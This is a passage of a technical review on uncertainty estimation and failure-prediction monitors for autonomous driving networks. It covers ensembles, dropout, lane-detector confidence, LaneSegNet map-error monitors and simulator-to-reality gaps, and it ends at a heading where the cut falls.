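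Predictions can be correct on average even if no single prediction is correct. Suppose drivers steer straight on 90% of frames, left on 5% and right on 5%. A model that ignores the camera and predicts those probabilities on every frame is marginally calibrated, even though it gives a 90% chance of steering straight in the middle of a bend. A model that confidently swaps left and right is also marginally calibrated, because left and right are equally common and the errors cancel in the average.

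Hoffmann and Klein therefore also checked how often the driver's angle fell inside the predicted intervals, and whether frames with a high predicted variance had large errors. They tried two priors for the ten weights: a *ridge* prior, which shrinks them all towards zero by the same amount, and a *horseshoe* prior, which adjusts the shrinkage for each weight. For one comparison, they used a mixture density network, which outputs a blend of 50 bell curves.

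| Method | Mean error | Within 2° | Interval coverage | Link between variance and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 2.16° | 65.1% | | |
| Ordinary PilotNet | 1.42° | 79.6% | | |
| Bayesian last layer, ridge | 1.34° | 82.2% | Most accurate | Almost none |
| Bayesian last layer, horseshoe | 1.29° | 82.7% | Close behind | Second strongest |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.41° | 80.1% | Unreliable | Almost none |
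| Mixture density network | 1.36° | 81.9% | Close behind | Strongest |

The version with the ridge prior had the most accurate intervals, but its variance was almost useless as a warning. Coverage is also an average. If bends make up 10% of the frames, intervals that always contain the driver's angle on straight road and never on bends have exactly 90% coverage. Conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals to guarantee a chosen coverage, has the same limitation. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLAPS* that the guarantee does not determine how wide the interval should be for each input. The mixture density network was not marginally calibrated, but its variance was the best guide to its errors, so it would probably make the better runtime monitor.

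Hoffmann and Klein suggest that Monte Carlo dropout gave unreliable intervals because they drew only 1,000 samples per image. This is unlikely, because the Chernoff bound puts a probability estimated from 1,000 samples within about 0.043 of the value it would converge to, with 95% confidence. More samples would therefore change the intervals very little. The fault is more likely in the distribution that dropout samples from.

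Hoffmann and Klein also looked at two single frames. In one, the lane split and a driver could go straight or right. The Bayesian last layers gave some probability to both options, while dropout and the mixture density network put almost all of it on one. The other frame showed a lane pattern missing from the training data, and all the methods gave high uncertainty. The frozen features had therefore not hidden that pattern, but one frame is little evidence about others. They acknowledge that their method ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers, and they leave open how much information this loses.

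## Dropout and ensembles in the Udacity simulator: predicting when the car will leave the road

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks that run on the same image, with their disagreement treated as uncertainty. Its members share no layers, unlike the Bayesian steering networks in CARLA, which shared their early ones. In tests in Udacity's driving simulator, ensembles predicted most departures from the road one to three seconds ahead, with far fewer false alarms than Monte Carlo dropout. Small ensembles did raise some false alarms, although the researchers also reported that ensembles raised none. The alarm thresholds came from only a few laps in sunny conditions.

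### Disagreement among five networks

The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and training data, but they start from different random weights and process the images in different orders. Training makes their outputs similar on the training images because each network has to match the same driver's steering. It doesn't force them to agree on images unlike these, so they often predict different steering angles for them.

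If f₁(x), …, f_N(x) are the members' steering angles for an image x, the ensemble steers by their mean μ and uses their variance as its uncertainty:

μ = (1/N) Σ fₙ(x)

variance = (1/N) Σ (fₙ(x) − μ)²

Here are invented outputs of five networks for three images. The correct angle is 5° to the right for all three, and negative angles are to the left.

| Image | Five outputs | Mean | Variance | Error of the mean |
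|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bend | 4.8°, 5.1°, 5.0°, 4.9°, 5.2° | 5° | 0.02 | 0° |
| Snow-covered bend | −8°, −3°, 1°, 4°, 6° | 0° | 25.2 | 5° |
| Bend with an old lane line still showing | −5.1°, −4.9°, −5.0°, −5.2°, −4.8° | −5° | 0.02 | 10° |

With a threshold of 1, the ensemble raises an alarm only for the snow. On the last image, all five networks follow the old line and steer the wrong way, but their variance is the same as on the clear bend.

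No ensemble can report this kind of error. If y is the correct angle, the average squared error of the members is exactly

(μ − y)² + variance

For the three images this gives 0.02, 50.2 and 100.02. Calculating the variance requires only the ensemble's outputs, but calculating the first term requires the correct angle. Adding networks makes the variance more precise but leaves the first term unknown.

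An engineer can make the networks in an ensemble less alike by giving them different designs, training settings or random samples of the data. This helps when the networks would otherwise share an accidental mistake, but not when they would learn the same mistake from any of the recordings, for example because none of the training roads had two sets of lines.

### Seventy-one laps and 265 failures

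Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. All their steering networks were versions of DAVE-2, the first PilotNet. They reused recordings from an earlier project, described by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, which fall into three groups:

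- 21 laps in severe conditions, such as snow at night, with large changes in light
- 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, at ten intensities each and without the changes in light
- 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately damaged networks, made by a tool that plants common development faults such as wrongly labelled training data or a poor learning rate

In these laps the car left the track 265 times. The earlier project counted 349 failures in its evaluation, and the later paper doesn't explain the difference.

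Grewal and colleagues tried seven dropout rates, from 5% to 35%, with 2 to 128 runs per image. Networks with dropout rates above 40% could not complete a lap. They also trained 138 networks on more than 32,000 sunny images and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

They set the alarm threshold with a gamma curve, as SelfOracle does, but fitted the curve to the highest variance in each short window of a sunny lap. They tried target false-alarm rates from 5% down to 0.001%.

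They then checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The simulated car drove at 30 mph, or about 13 m per second. In earlier work with this simulator, researchers had judged three seconds enough to prevent a failure at that speed.

### Attention maps as a rival warning

The comparison also included SelfOracle, which measures how well an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image, and ThirdEye, which maps the parts of the image that the steering network responds to. ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the steering angle, and averages the results into an attention map. On a normal road, most of the bright areas in the map lie along the lane edges. Before a failure, they may spread into the background.

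Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of turning the map into a score: its average brightness, its change from one frame to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. The last two did best, and Grewal and colleagues used the frame-to-frame change.

### Detection, precision and the F3 score

These are averages over the three groups of laps and the three warning times. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

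| Monitor | Target false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Precision | F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 94% | 78% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 96% | 79% | 92% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 92% | 37% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 64 runs | 1% | 89% | 36% | 73% | |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 1% | 88% | 36% | 74% | 46.9 ms |
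| SelfOracle | 1% | 79% | 60% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 88% | 24% | 66% | 105 times the ensembles' |

The F3 score combines the detection rate, or recall R, with the precision P:

F3 = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

This is the same as 1/F3 = 0.1/P + 0.9/R, so recall has nine times the weight of precision. A monitor that catches every failure with 42% precision scores 88%, while one that catches 42% of failures with no false alarms scores 45%. Grewal and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed failure can cause a crash, whereas a false alarm is mostly a nuisance. This weighting is reasonable for a warning light but less so for a system that brakes automatically.

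The F3 score can also make a poor monitor look good. If a quarter of the windows in a test came before failures, an alarm that sounded constantly would have 25% precision and 100% recall. Its F3 would be 77%, slightly above the best dropout result. Precision and recall are therefore more useful separately.

The ensemble of 50 detected 94% of failures, against 88% for ThirdEye and 79% for SelfOracle. The paper's claim that its methods detected 6 to 15% more failures matches these gaps, which are in percentage points. The gaps in F3 are larger because ThirdEye and SelfOracle also raised more false alarms.

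The three best dropout versions all used the lowest rate, 5%, and running them more often didn't improve them. Their low precision may be partly because ordinary dropout works poorly in convolutional layers, and these networks had dropout between all their layers. The difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not statistically significant.

The results behind these averages differ widely between conditions. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of failures detected, followed by the precision in per cent.

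| | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 | Dropout, 32 runs | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 100 / 42 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 22 | 95 / 72 | 94 / 19 |
| Milder weather | 89 / 91 | 90 / 91 | 83 / 26 | 84 / 44 | 75 / 12 |
| Damaged networks | 92 / 100 | 93 / 98 | 95 / 63 | 57 / 65 | 95 / 43 |
| 1 second before failure | 100 / 81 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 39 | 94 / 67 | 93 / 25 |
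| 2 seconds before | 97 / 81 | 99 / 100 | 95 / 38 | 79 / 60 | 89 / 25 |
| 3 seconds before | 84 / 71 | 84 / 89 | 83 / 34 | 64 / 53 | 82 / 24 |

Even the ensemble of 50 missed about one failure in six when predicting three seconds ahead. In milder weather it missed 30%, so there were often only two seconds to respond.

In severe weather, only the ensemble of 50 beat both other methods, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles did so under all conditions. SelfOracle had an F3 of 92%, compared with 87% for the ensembles of 5 and 10, because a larger share of its alarms were correct. Severe weather changes the whole image, which is the easiest case for a monitor that measures how familiar an image is. SelfOracle did much worse with damaged networks, because the sunny road looked familiar until the car was already leaving it.

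The choice of versions also favours the new methods somewhat. Grewal and colleagues picked the three best of 30 ensembles, the three best of 63 dropout versions and the best target false-alarm rate for each, all using the same test results. They also tried several combinations of networks for small ensembles, but used only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. This probably matters little for the main comparison, because ensembles did well at every target rate tested.

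### How an earlier ranking reversed

Changing the test procedure can reverse which monitor scores higher. In the 2022 experiments, ThirdEye's best version had an average F3 of 85% and SelfOracle had 57%. When Grewal and colleagues tested both monitors on the same collection of laps, SelfOracle scored 75% and ThirdEye 66%.

They attribute the change to the length of the detection windows. The earlier test counted 15 frames as one second in every lap, although different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. The new test used each lap's actual frame rate. It also gave SelfOracle a stricter target, 1% instead of 5%.

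SelfOracle's original score may have been too low for another reason. In severe weather, the ThirdEye paper lists a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 of 33%, but that precision and recall give an F3 of 68%. Averaging separate scores for each kind of weather could account for some of the gap. With 68% in place of 33%, SelfOracle's overall average would have been about 69%, still below ThirdEye's but much closer to it.

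### Were there really no false alarms?

Grewal and colleagues state in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with a relatively small number of networks. This is true of the ensemble of 50 in severe weather, and in the other two groups up to two seconds before a failure. But in severe weather the ensembles of 5 and 10 had a precision of 42%, which means they raised about 1.4 false alarms for every correct one.

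It is also unclear whether the false alarms came from safe driving in sunny or abnormal conditions. Grewal and colleagues write in the method section that false alarms come from sunny laps, but in the results they attribute the low precision of some monitors to measuring it in abnormal conditions.

If the first description is right, the test of false alarms was very easy. The sunny driving consisted of one lap for each group of recordings, with an undamaged network. The thresholds were set on these same laps so that almost no window would exceed them, which would guarantee few alarms there. Such a test would not show how the detector responds to harmless drizzle, which caused many of SelfOracle's false alarms in its original experiments.

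The sunny laps were also too short to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as the 0.1% target. Two laps that the group used for timing had 11,031 images, so at 15 images per second, three laps would contain about 1,100 one-second windows. Even if none of these set off an alarm, the laps would rule out only rates above about 0.27%, or one false alarm every six minutes, with 95% confidence. Meeting the target therefore depends on the gamma curve having the right shape in its upper tail, where the laps provide almost no data.

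If the second description is right, 100% precision in milder weather is more impressive, because it means the ensembles raised no false alarms while the car drove safely through rain. The low precision in severe weather fits this description better, because a target of 0.1% should produce less than one false alarm in a sunny lap, too few to outnumber the correct alarms.

On either reading, the thresholds might not work on a new road. Grewal and colleagues do not say how many tracks the recordings cover, and they describe no test on a track outside the training data. Suppose the standard deviation of five networks' outputs is typically 5% of the steering angle. On a bend that needs 4°, the standard deviation is 0.2° and the variance is 0.04. On one that needs 12°, the variance is 0.36. If the training track had only gentle bends and its threshold was 0.1, every sharp bend on the new road would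 set off an alarm, even if all five networks steered adequately.

An engineer could fit a new threshold after a safe drive on the new road, but only the old one is available the first time the car drives there.

### Whose failures the ensembles predicted

The experiment probably didn't test whether an ensemble can reveal faults in its own training, although the high detection rate for damaged networks suggests that it can. Grewal and colleagues reused recordings of earlier drives and kept only newly trained networks that could complete several laps without trouble. The ensembles therefore seem to have consisted of undamaged networks processing images recorded while a different, damaged network was steering the car.

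In that case, the damaged network probably triggered the alarms by steering the car off-centre, where the healthy networks disagreed about the steering angle. The result is still useful because it shows that an ensemble can supervise another network. But a manufacturer with five healthy networks could use them to steer instead. If it had unknowingly trained all five on the same wrong labels, they might all predict the same wrong angle, as on the bend with the old lane line.

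ThirdEye provides more direct evidence that a network's faults can be detected from the network itself, because Stocco and colleagues computed its attention maps from the damaged networks. In the later test, it detected 95% of these failures, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

### The cost of running several networks

A camera that takes 20 images per second leaves 50 ms to process each one, so even the ensemble of 50 was fast enough. Grewal and colleagues measured these times on a desktop processor that ran up to 16 tasks at once. A car's computer that had to run the networks one after another would take longer, which would shrink the ensemble's advantage over dropout. Each network takes up only about 4.7 MB, but the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB of memory, compared with 635 MB for the best dropout version.

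ThirdEye was the slowest because it computes an attention map for every image. Stocco and colleagues had argued that ThirdEye was more practical than measuring uncertainty, which they thought needed too much computation to run while driving. The later measurements suggest the opposite. ThirdEye does have one of the advantages they claimed, since it works with an existing steering network without retraining.

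### What tests on photographs had shown

The Udacity results agree with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an influential comparison from five years earlier. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images, text and online advertisements under increasing distribution shift. For photographs, they applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. As the damage grew, every method became less accurate and gave worse uncertainty estimates.

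Ensembles of ten networks were the most robust overall. Increasing the number to 50 helped, but five networks provided most of the benefit. The group trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether ensembles do better only because they are larger. Under moderate or severe damage, the larger single networks did no better than the smaller ones, so the benefit probably comes from combining separate networks.

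In the same comparison, dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer did worse on damaged photographs than an ordinary classifier with no uncertainty method. This is further evidence against relying on frozen early layers, as the CARLA networks did.

The ranking was different on small images of handwritten digits, where variational inference was the most robust method, though it was hard to get working on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the ranking on digits does not predict the ranking on other data. Results from a simulator track with uniform asphalt and clean lines may likewise be poor predictors of results on real roads.

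Later work has mostly supported the warning about shift, although the newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested are a partial exception. *Trust Issues* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data. Grewal and colleagues extended the comparison to steering and to failures of the whole car, and ensembles again outperformed dropout.

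### From the simulator to a physical car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how well simulated failures match real ones. They trained a DAVE-2 network on about 180,000 camera images from a small car that had to follow the lane and steer around obstacles on an indoor track. They then ran the same drives with the physical car and in a simulator with a detailed copy of the car and track.

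Simulated and real runs could give opposite results. In one scenario, with an obstacle on a bend, the network left the track in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. In a second room with a different floor and background, it succeeded in all three simulated runs but left the track in all three real ones. If the true failure rates in simulation and reality were equal, a split as extreme as the first would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A split as extreme as the second would happen 10% of the time, so that result is less certain.

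Two intermediate tests showed that the difference came more from the camera images than from the car's mechanics. When the physical car drove while the network received simulated images, it still failed all five runs in the first scenario. When the network received real camera images with only the obstacles drawn in, the car failed none, as in the fully real test. In the second room, the car failed all three runs with these mixed images, again matching the fully real test.

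Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated many uncertainty monitors only in simulators, though they did not test a monitor themselves. Their network was trained on real images, so simulated images differed from its training data. The networks in the Udacity tests were trained and tested in the simulator. Using them in a physical car would require new training images and new thresholds, because changing light and camera noise could raise the ensemble's variance during normal driving.

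The warning times may not carry over to a real car either, since they depend on how quickly a steering error takes the car off the road. Given the same steering commands, the small car's left turns had an average radius of about 1 m in simulation and 1.8 m in reality. The ranking of the monitors is somewhat more likely to hold, because ensembles also beat dropout in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests on photographs and text.

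Comparing simulators can reduce the risk of relying on a misleading one. Biagiola and colleagues ran three lane-following networks on hundreds of generated roads in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and counted a failure only when both agreed. The two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. However, they checked these predictions against a digital copy of a small electric car, so the result shows agreement with a more faithful simulation, not with a physical car on a track.

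## LaneSegNet: predicting when a lane map is wrong

LaneSegNet is a network that turns images from seven cameras into a map of the lanes around a car. A separate planner or controller uses the map to steer, so a lane drawn half a metre too far left can pull the car half a metre to the left. Lane detectors' confidence in each lane mostly indicates whether the lane exists, not whether it is in the right place, so separate monitors are needed to detect bad maps. In 2026 three researchers tested monitors that try to identify LaneSegNet's bad maps frame by frame. The best one used only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn, and adding information from inside the network brought no measurable improvement.

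### A confidence score for each lane

Many lane detectors begin with a fixed set of candidate lines. *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 192 candidates, each with 72 points. The network moves and bends the candidates to fit the image and gives each a score for "lane" and a score for "not a lane", which softmax converts into a confidence. The detector then discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold (0.4 in CLRNet, a widely used detector). Where several of the remaining candidates overlap, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

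During training, each candidate counts as either a lane or not a lane. A candidate exactly on the paint and one slightly beside it can both count as lanes, so training does little to make the network more confident about the better one. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between a candidate's confidence and its overlap with the true lane, which means confidence accounts for about 16% of the variation in overlap.

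They added an output q, trained to predict the overlap, and combined it with the confidence p:

score = p × (0.4 + 0.6q)

Suppose one candidate has p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and an overlapping one has p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. Using confidence alone, the detector would keep the first candidate, which is badly placed. The combined scores are 0.63 and 0.75, so it keeps the well-placed second candidate instead. The correlation with overlap rose to 0.69.

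Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection*, get a similar effect without adding an output. They freeze the rest of the detector and retrain its classification layer so that the existing confidence follows the overlap. This mainly reduced false lanes. Most of their accuracy gain came from a separate change to the network's features.

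Like the variance output of a steering network, both methods learn only from the training images, so their scores are doubtful on unfamiliar roads.

### Night, glare and missing lines

Researchers usually compare lane detectors by their F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which gives equal weight to precision P (the share of predicted lanes that are correct) and recall R (the share of true lanes that are detected). On CULane, which has 133,235 frames from about 55 hours of driving, each lane is treated as a strip 30 pixels wide. A prediction is correct if the overlap between its strip and the true one is more than half of the total area they cover. For two vertical strips whose centres are d pixels apart, that ratio is (30 − d)/(30 + d), so a line can be almost 10 pixels off and still count as correct.

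This table gives F1 scores in per cent for SCNN, a 2018 detector, and for two recent ones, GFSR and the detector from *DiffusionLane* (2025).

| CULane category | SCNN, 2018 | DiffusionLane, October 2025 | GFSR, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Glare | 58.5 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| No line | 43.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
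| All images | 71.6 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Wang and colleagues claimed that the 81.5% was a new best result. Detectors have improved most in the hard categories, but roads without visible lines remain very difficult. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 55% means that the detector misses 45% of the lanes and that 45% of the lanes it draws are wrong.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of darkness. Crowded roads and bends have separate categories, so the "normal" images are the easy part of daytime driving, whereas the night images may include all kinds of road. *PoseDriver* (2026) compares each condition with the average over all images and uses a looser rule for a correct lane. Its F1 was 63.6% overall, 61.0% at night and 58.3% in extreme weather.

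CULane's training and test images also come from the same collection, so its night scenes are hard but not necessarily unfamiliar. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, tested distribution shift more directly. They trained CLRNet on one kind of driving and tested it on others:

| Trained on | F1, same conditions | F1, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residential areas | 60% | Highway 60%, suburbs 57%, urban 41%, parking lots 37% |
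| Clear weather | 61% | Fog 63%, cloudy 55%, overcast 54%, rain 47% |
| Daytime | 63% | Night 61%, dawn or dusk 56% |

A new kind of street reduced performance more than darkness did. The detector scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, perhaps because the foggy recordings showed easier roads. *HG-Lane* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of weather from that of the road by generating snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes from ordinary CULane images. This requires no new lane labels, but the weather is artificial.

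None of these tests reserves whole cities for testing, so they don't show how much accuracy a detector loses in a new city. The TuLane benchmark makes a more drastic change, with training on simulated roads and testing on real ones. *DiffusionLane* reports a false-positive rate of 26% and a false-negative rate of 16% on this benchmark, compared with about 2% each for the same design trained and tested on real highway images. Accuracy, which the benchmark calculates from individual lane points, fell only from 97% to 91%, so a detector can produce many false lanes with only a modest drop in accuracy.

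### Does average confidence reveal the drop?

An engineer who uses a detector in a new area has no labels there, but can still average the detector's confidence. Wu and colleagues used this average to estimate F1 for clips of about 200 frames. The estimate was off by 0.130 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two methods that correct for overconfidence did worse. One measures the gap between average confidence and F1 on familiar clips and subtracts it from the average confidence on new ones. If confidence averages 0.75 on familiar clips where F1 is 0.60, a new clip with an average confidence of 0.70 gets an estimated F1 of 0.55. This method's average error was 0.176, which suggests that the gap changes with conditions.

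Average confidence also fails when the detector finds no lanes, because there is nothing to average. An empty result may be correct, for instance while the car turns at a junction, or the detector may have missed every lane. LanePerf, the group's estimator, therefore adds features from a separate network that processes the whole image. This reduced the average error to 0.117, which is still larger than seven of the ten changes in the table above. LanePerf also estimates accuracy for a whole clip, while a runtime monitor has to assess each frame.

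### From seven cameras to a map

Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) designed LaneSegNet to produce a map that a planner can use directly. Its seven cameras together cover the full circle around the car (*Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

A convolutional network, ResNet-50, extracts features from each image. A transformer then combines them into a grid that represents the ground seen from above. The grid has 200 × 100 cells and covers 50 m ahead of and behind the car and 25 m to each side, so each cell is half a metre wide.

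The next stage starts with 200 candidate lane segments. In each of six layers, it collects features from points spread along each segment's current outline, then corrects the outline. Ordinary attention modules sample around a single centre point, which suits compact objects such as cars but can miss the ends of a long lane. Replacing an ordinary module with one that samples along the outline raised the network's main accuracy score from 28.7 to 32.6 out of 100.

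Each finished segment has a centreline of ten points in three dimensions. The network predicts an offset for each point, which it adds to get the left boundary and subtracts to get the right one. It also predicts the type of line on each side (solid, dashed or invisible), the segments that follow this one, and a confidence score.

LaneSegNet scored 32.3 out of 100 on lane segments alone, even with errors of one to three metres allowed, so many of its maps contain mistakes for a monitor to find. Researchers still build on the network, and *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results from an addition to it.

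### Measuring the error of a map

In their September 2026 preprint *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Nikhil Advani, Vishwajeet Hogale and Saurav Kumar counted a map as a failure if its lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones, as measured by the Chamfer distance.

The Chamfer distance is the mean of two averages. The first is the average gap between each point on the predicted line and the nearest point on the true line, and the second is the same average taken from the true line to the predicted one. Suppose a true lane line runs straight ahead with points at 0, 10 and 20 m, and the corresponding predicted points are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m to its left. The average gap is 0.6 m in both directions, so the Chamfer distance is 0.6 m.

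Measuring gaps in both directions matters when the predicted line is too short. If the true line has points at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 m and the prediction stops at 20 m, every predicted point lies on the true line, so the average gap from the prediction to the true line is 0. The gaps from the true line's points to the prediction are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20 m, which average 6 m. The Chamfer distance is the mean of these two averages, 3 m.

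Advani and colleagues kept the predicted lanes that were within 25 m of the car and had a confidence of at least 0.30. They paired each with at most one true lane and accepted only reasonably close pairs. For each pair, they averaged the Chamfer distances of the centreline and the two boundaries, then averaged over all pairs to get the frame's score. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so an error of half a metre uses up most of the margin.

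Averaging the error over a frame can hide the error that matters most. If the car's own lane is 1.4 m off and four other lanes are 0.2 m off, the average error is 0.44 m and the frame counts as a success.

### Three kinds of monitor

The researchers compared monitors on 4,439 validation frames. All the monitors left LaneSegNet unchanged.

The novelty monitors measure how unusual LaneSegNet's internal features are. The researchers fitted a mixture of many bell curves to the features of the training frames, so a frame scores high if its features fall where the curves are low. Like reconstruction error, the score itself requires no examples of failure.

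Another group of monitors uses small neural networks trained on internal features to predict which frames fail. They need labelled failures, which came from the training frames. LaneSegNet had probably learned from those frames too, so its errors on them may be milder than on new roads.

The output monitors learn from the same labels but use only the predicted lanes. The best one reduces each map to 167 numbers, including the lanes' confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, how steady their width is, and how nearly they duplicate each other.

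| Information used | Method | AUROC | Frames flagged | Mean error, flagged | Mean error, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera features | Novelty | 0.679 | 29% | 0.60 m | 0.46 m |
| Features of the ground grid | Novelty | 0.729 | 16% | 0.66 m | 0.47 m |
| Camera and grid features | Trained | 0.780 | 32% | 0.64 m | 0.44 m |
| Predicted lanes | Trained | 0.825 | 33% | 0.65 m | 0.43 m |
| All of these | Trained | 0.811 | 36% | 0.65 m | 0.42 m |

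Adding the internal features to the monitor that used only the predicted lanes changed its AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Over five repeated training runs, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs raised AUROC by 0.007, and again the interval included zero.

These intervals rule out a large benefit from the internal features but are consistent with a gain of one or two hundredths. A gain that small would hardly matter in practice. After the riskiest 20% of frames were removed, the failure rate among the rest was 32.9% with the output monitor and 32.8% with the combined scores.

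### Why a good predictor can add nothing

An internal feature can predict failure well on its own and still be redundant. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 maps have ragged lanes and 500 have smooth ones, and the feature is usually high when the lanes are ragged.

| | Feature high | Feature low |
|---|---|---|
| Ragged lanes | 240 of 400 fail (60%) | 60 of 100 fail (60%) |
| Smooth lanes | 20 of 100 fail (20%) | 80 of 400 fail (20%) |
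| All maps | 260 of 500 fail (52%) | 140 of 500 fail (28%) |

The feature predicts failure only because it is a sign of ragged lanes. Maps fail almost twice as often when the feature is high, but when an engineer can see that the lanes are ragged, the failure rate is 60% whatever the feature's value.

The output monitor beat the one with internal access, which received only a summary of LaneSegNet's features. The complete features must contain everything that the lanes reveal about an image, since LaneSegNet calculates the lanes from them. But the summary kept only a single set of values for each quarter of the 20,000-cell ground grid, which is far too coarse to show a wobbling boundary. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate monitor might still extract something useful.

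The results therefore don't justify using simple summaries of internal features in a monitor, though the features themselves may still be useful. An output monitor also has a practical advantage, because a car maker can use one even if the network's supplier doesn't give access to its internals. But it can miss errors in a map that looks plausible, such as a smooth, confident lane that follows an old line. Internal features would help most in these cases, provided that they respond to the faded paint at all.

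The researchers found the same pattern in VAD, a network that plans a car's path. They called a plan a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. An output monitor, which used the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, reached 0.924, and adding the internal features gave 0.917. The output monitor had an advantage because this error is calculated from the planned path, so the researchers also tested how well the monitors predicted whether the plan would touch the edge of the road. The internal features scored 0.780, the output monitor 0.818 and the two combined 0.802. A monitor can also get a fairly high AUROC just by detecting turns. The driving command alone scored 0.795 at predicting which plans would end in the wrong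 direction, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp bends, no monitor did much better than guessing.

### The frames that were left out

The Chamfer score can be computed only for frames with at least one accepted pair of lanes, so Advani and colleagues excluded the others. The excluded frames may include the worst failures, in which LaneSegNet drew no lane or only lanes far from any real one. The full validation set has about 4,800 frames, so they left out roughly 360, or 7 to 8%.

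The score can also leave out severe errors in the remaining frames. The rule for accepting a pair rejects a nearby lane shifted sideways by more than about 2 m. In the earlier example, the car's own lane was 1.4 m off and the frame scored 0.44 m. If that lane were 2.5 m off and matched no other lane, it would drop out of the average and the score would improve to 0.2 m. Missed and invented lanes also have no effect on the score.

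Even by this lenient measure, the best monitor missed many failures. About 33% of the remaining frames failed after it rejected the 20% it rated riskiest, and 23% failed after it rejected 40%. A car that ignores two maps in five can't follow its lane for long unless it can rely on earlier maps or other sensors. The failure rate also depends on the half-metre limit. With a limit of 0.3 m, 80% of all frames would count as failures, and with 0.75 m only 14% would.

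The audit also used recorded frames, with no car steering by LaneSegNet's maps, so it did not measure how often a bad map would have taken a car out of its lane. The training and validation frames came from the same dataset, and the researchers say monitors still need testing on other datasets and under distribution shift.

### Networks that report their own uncertainty

Engineers can train a mapping network to output its uncertainty along with the map, instead of adding a monitor to a finished network. Advani and colleagues mention several examples. Gu and colleagues (2024) had such networks output an uncertainty for each point of a line. COMap (2025) outputs its confidence estimates as bell curves. MapDiffusion (2025) learns a distribution over plausible maps, so an engineer can sample several maps of the same scene and measure how much they differ.

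Uncertainty for each point is more useful to a controller than one alarm for the whole frame. If the centreline of the car's lane has a standard deviation of 0.1 m at 10 m ahead and 0.8 m at 40 m, the car can keep following the near part and slow down before it reaches the less certain part. A frame-level monitor would either accept the whole map or reject it, perhaps because of a lane on the other side of the road.

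The disadvantage is that the mapping network has to change, which may affect its accuracy and isn't possible with a closed product. Such a network can still assign high confidence to a wrong map on unfamiliar roads. UIGenMap (2025) addresses part of this problem by using uncertainty to help a mapping network work in new regions. The audit included none of these networks, so it is unknown whether their own uncertainty would predict bad maps better than a classifier that uses only the finished lanes.

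## The DonkeyCar experiments: correcting overconfidence on a physical track

The monitors for LaneSegNet rank frames by risk, but a controller needs the probability of failure to set a car's speed. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that probability on a DonkeyCar, a small camera-guided car. Their network estimates the probability that the car will be on the track a given number of steps ahead, and a correction lowers its confidence when the images look unfamiliar. Under four faults, the average calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best rival method. However, a predictor that output 50% on every frame would have scored about 0.110, so the low error is weak evidence that the corrected probabilities are useful.

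### The car and the question

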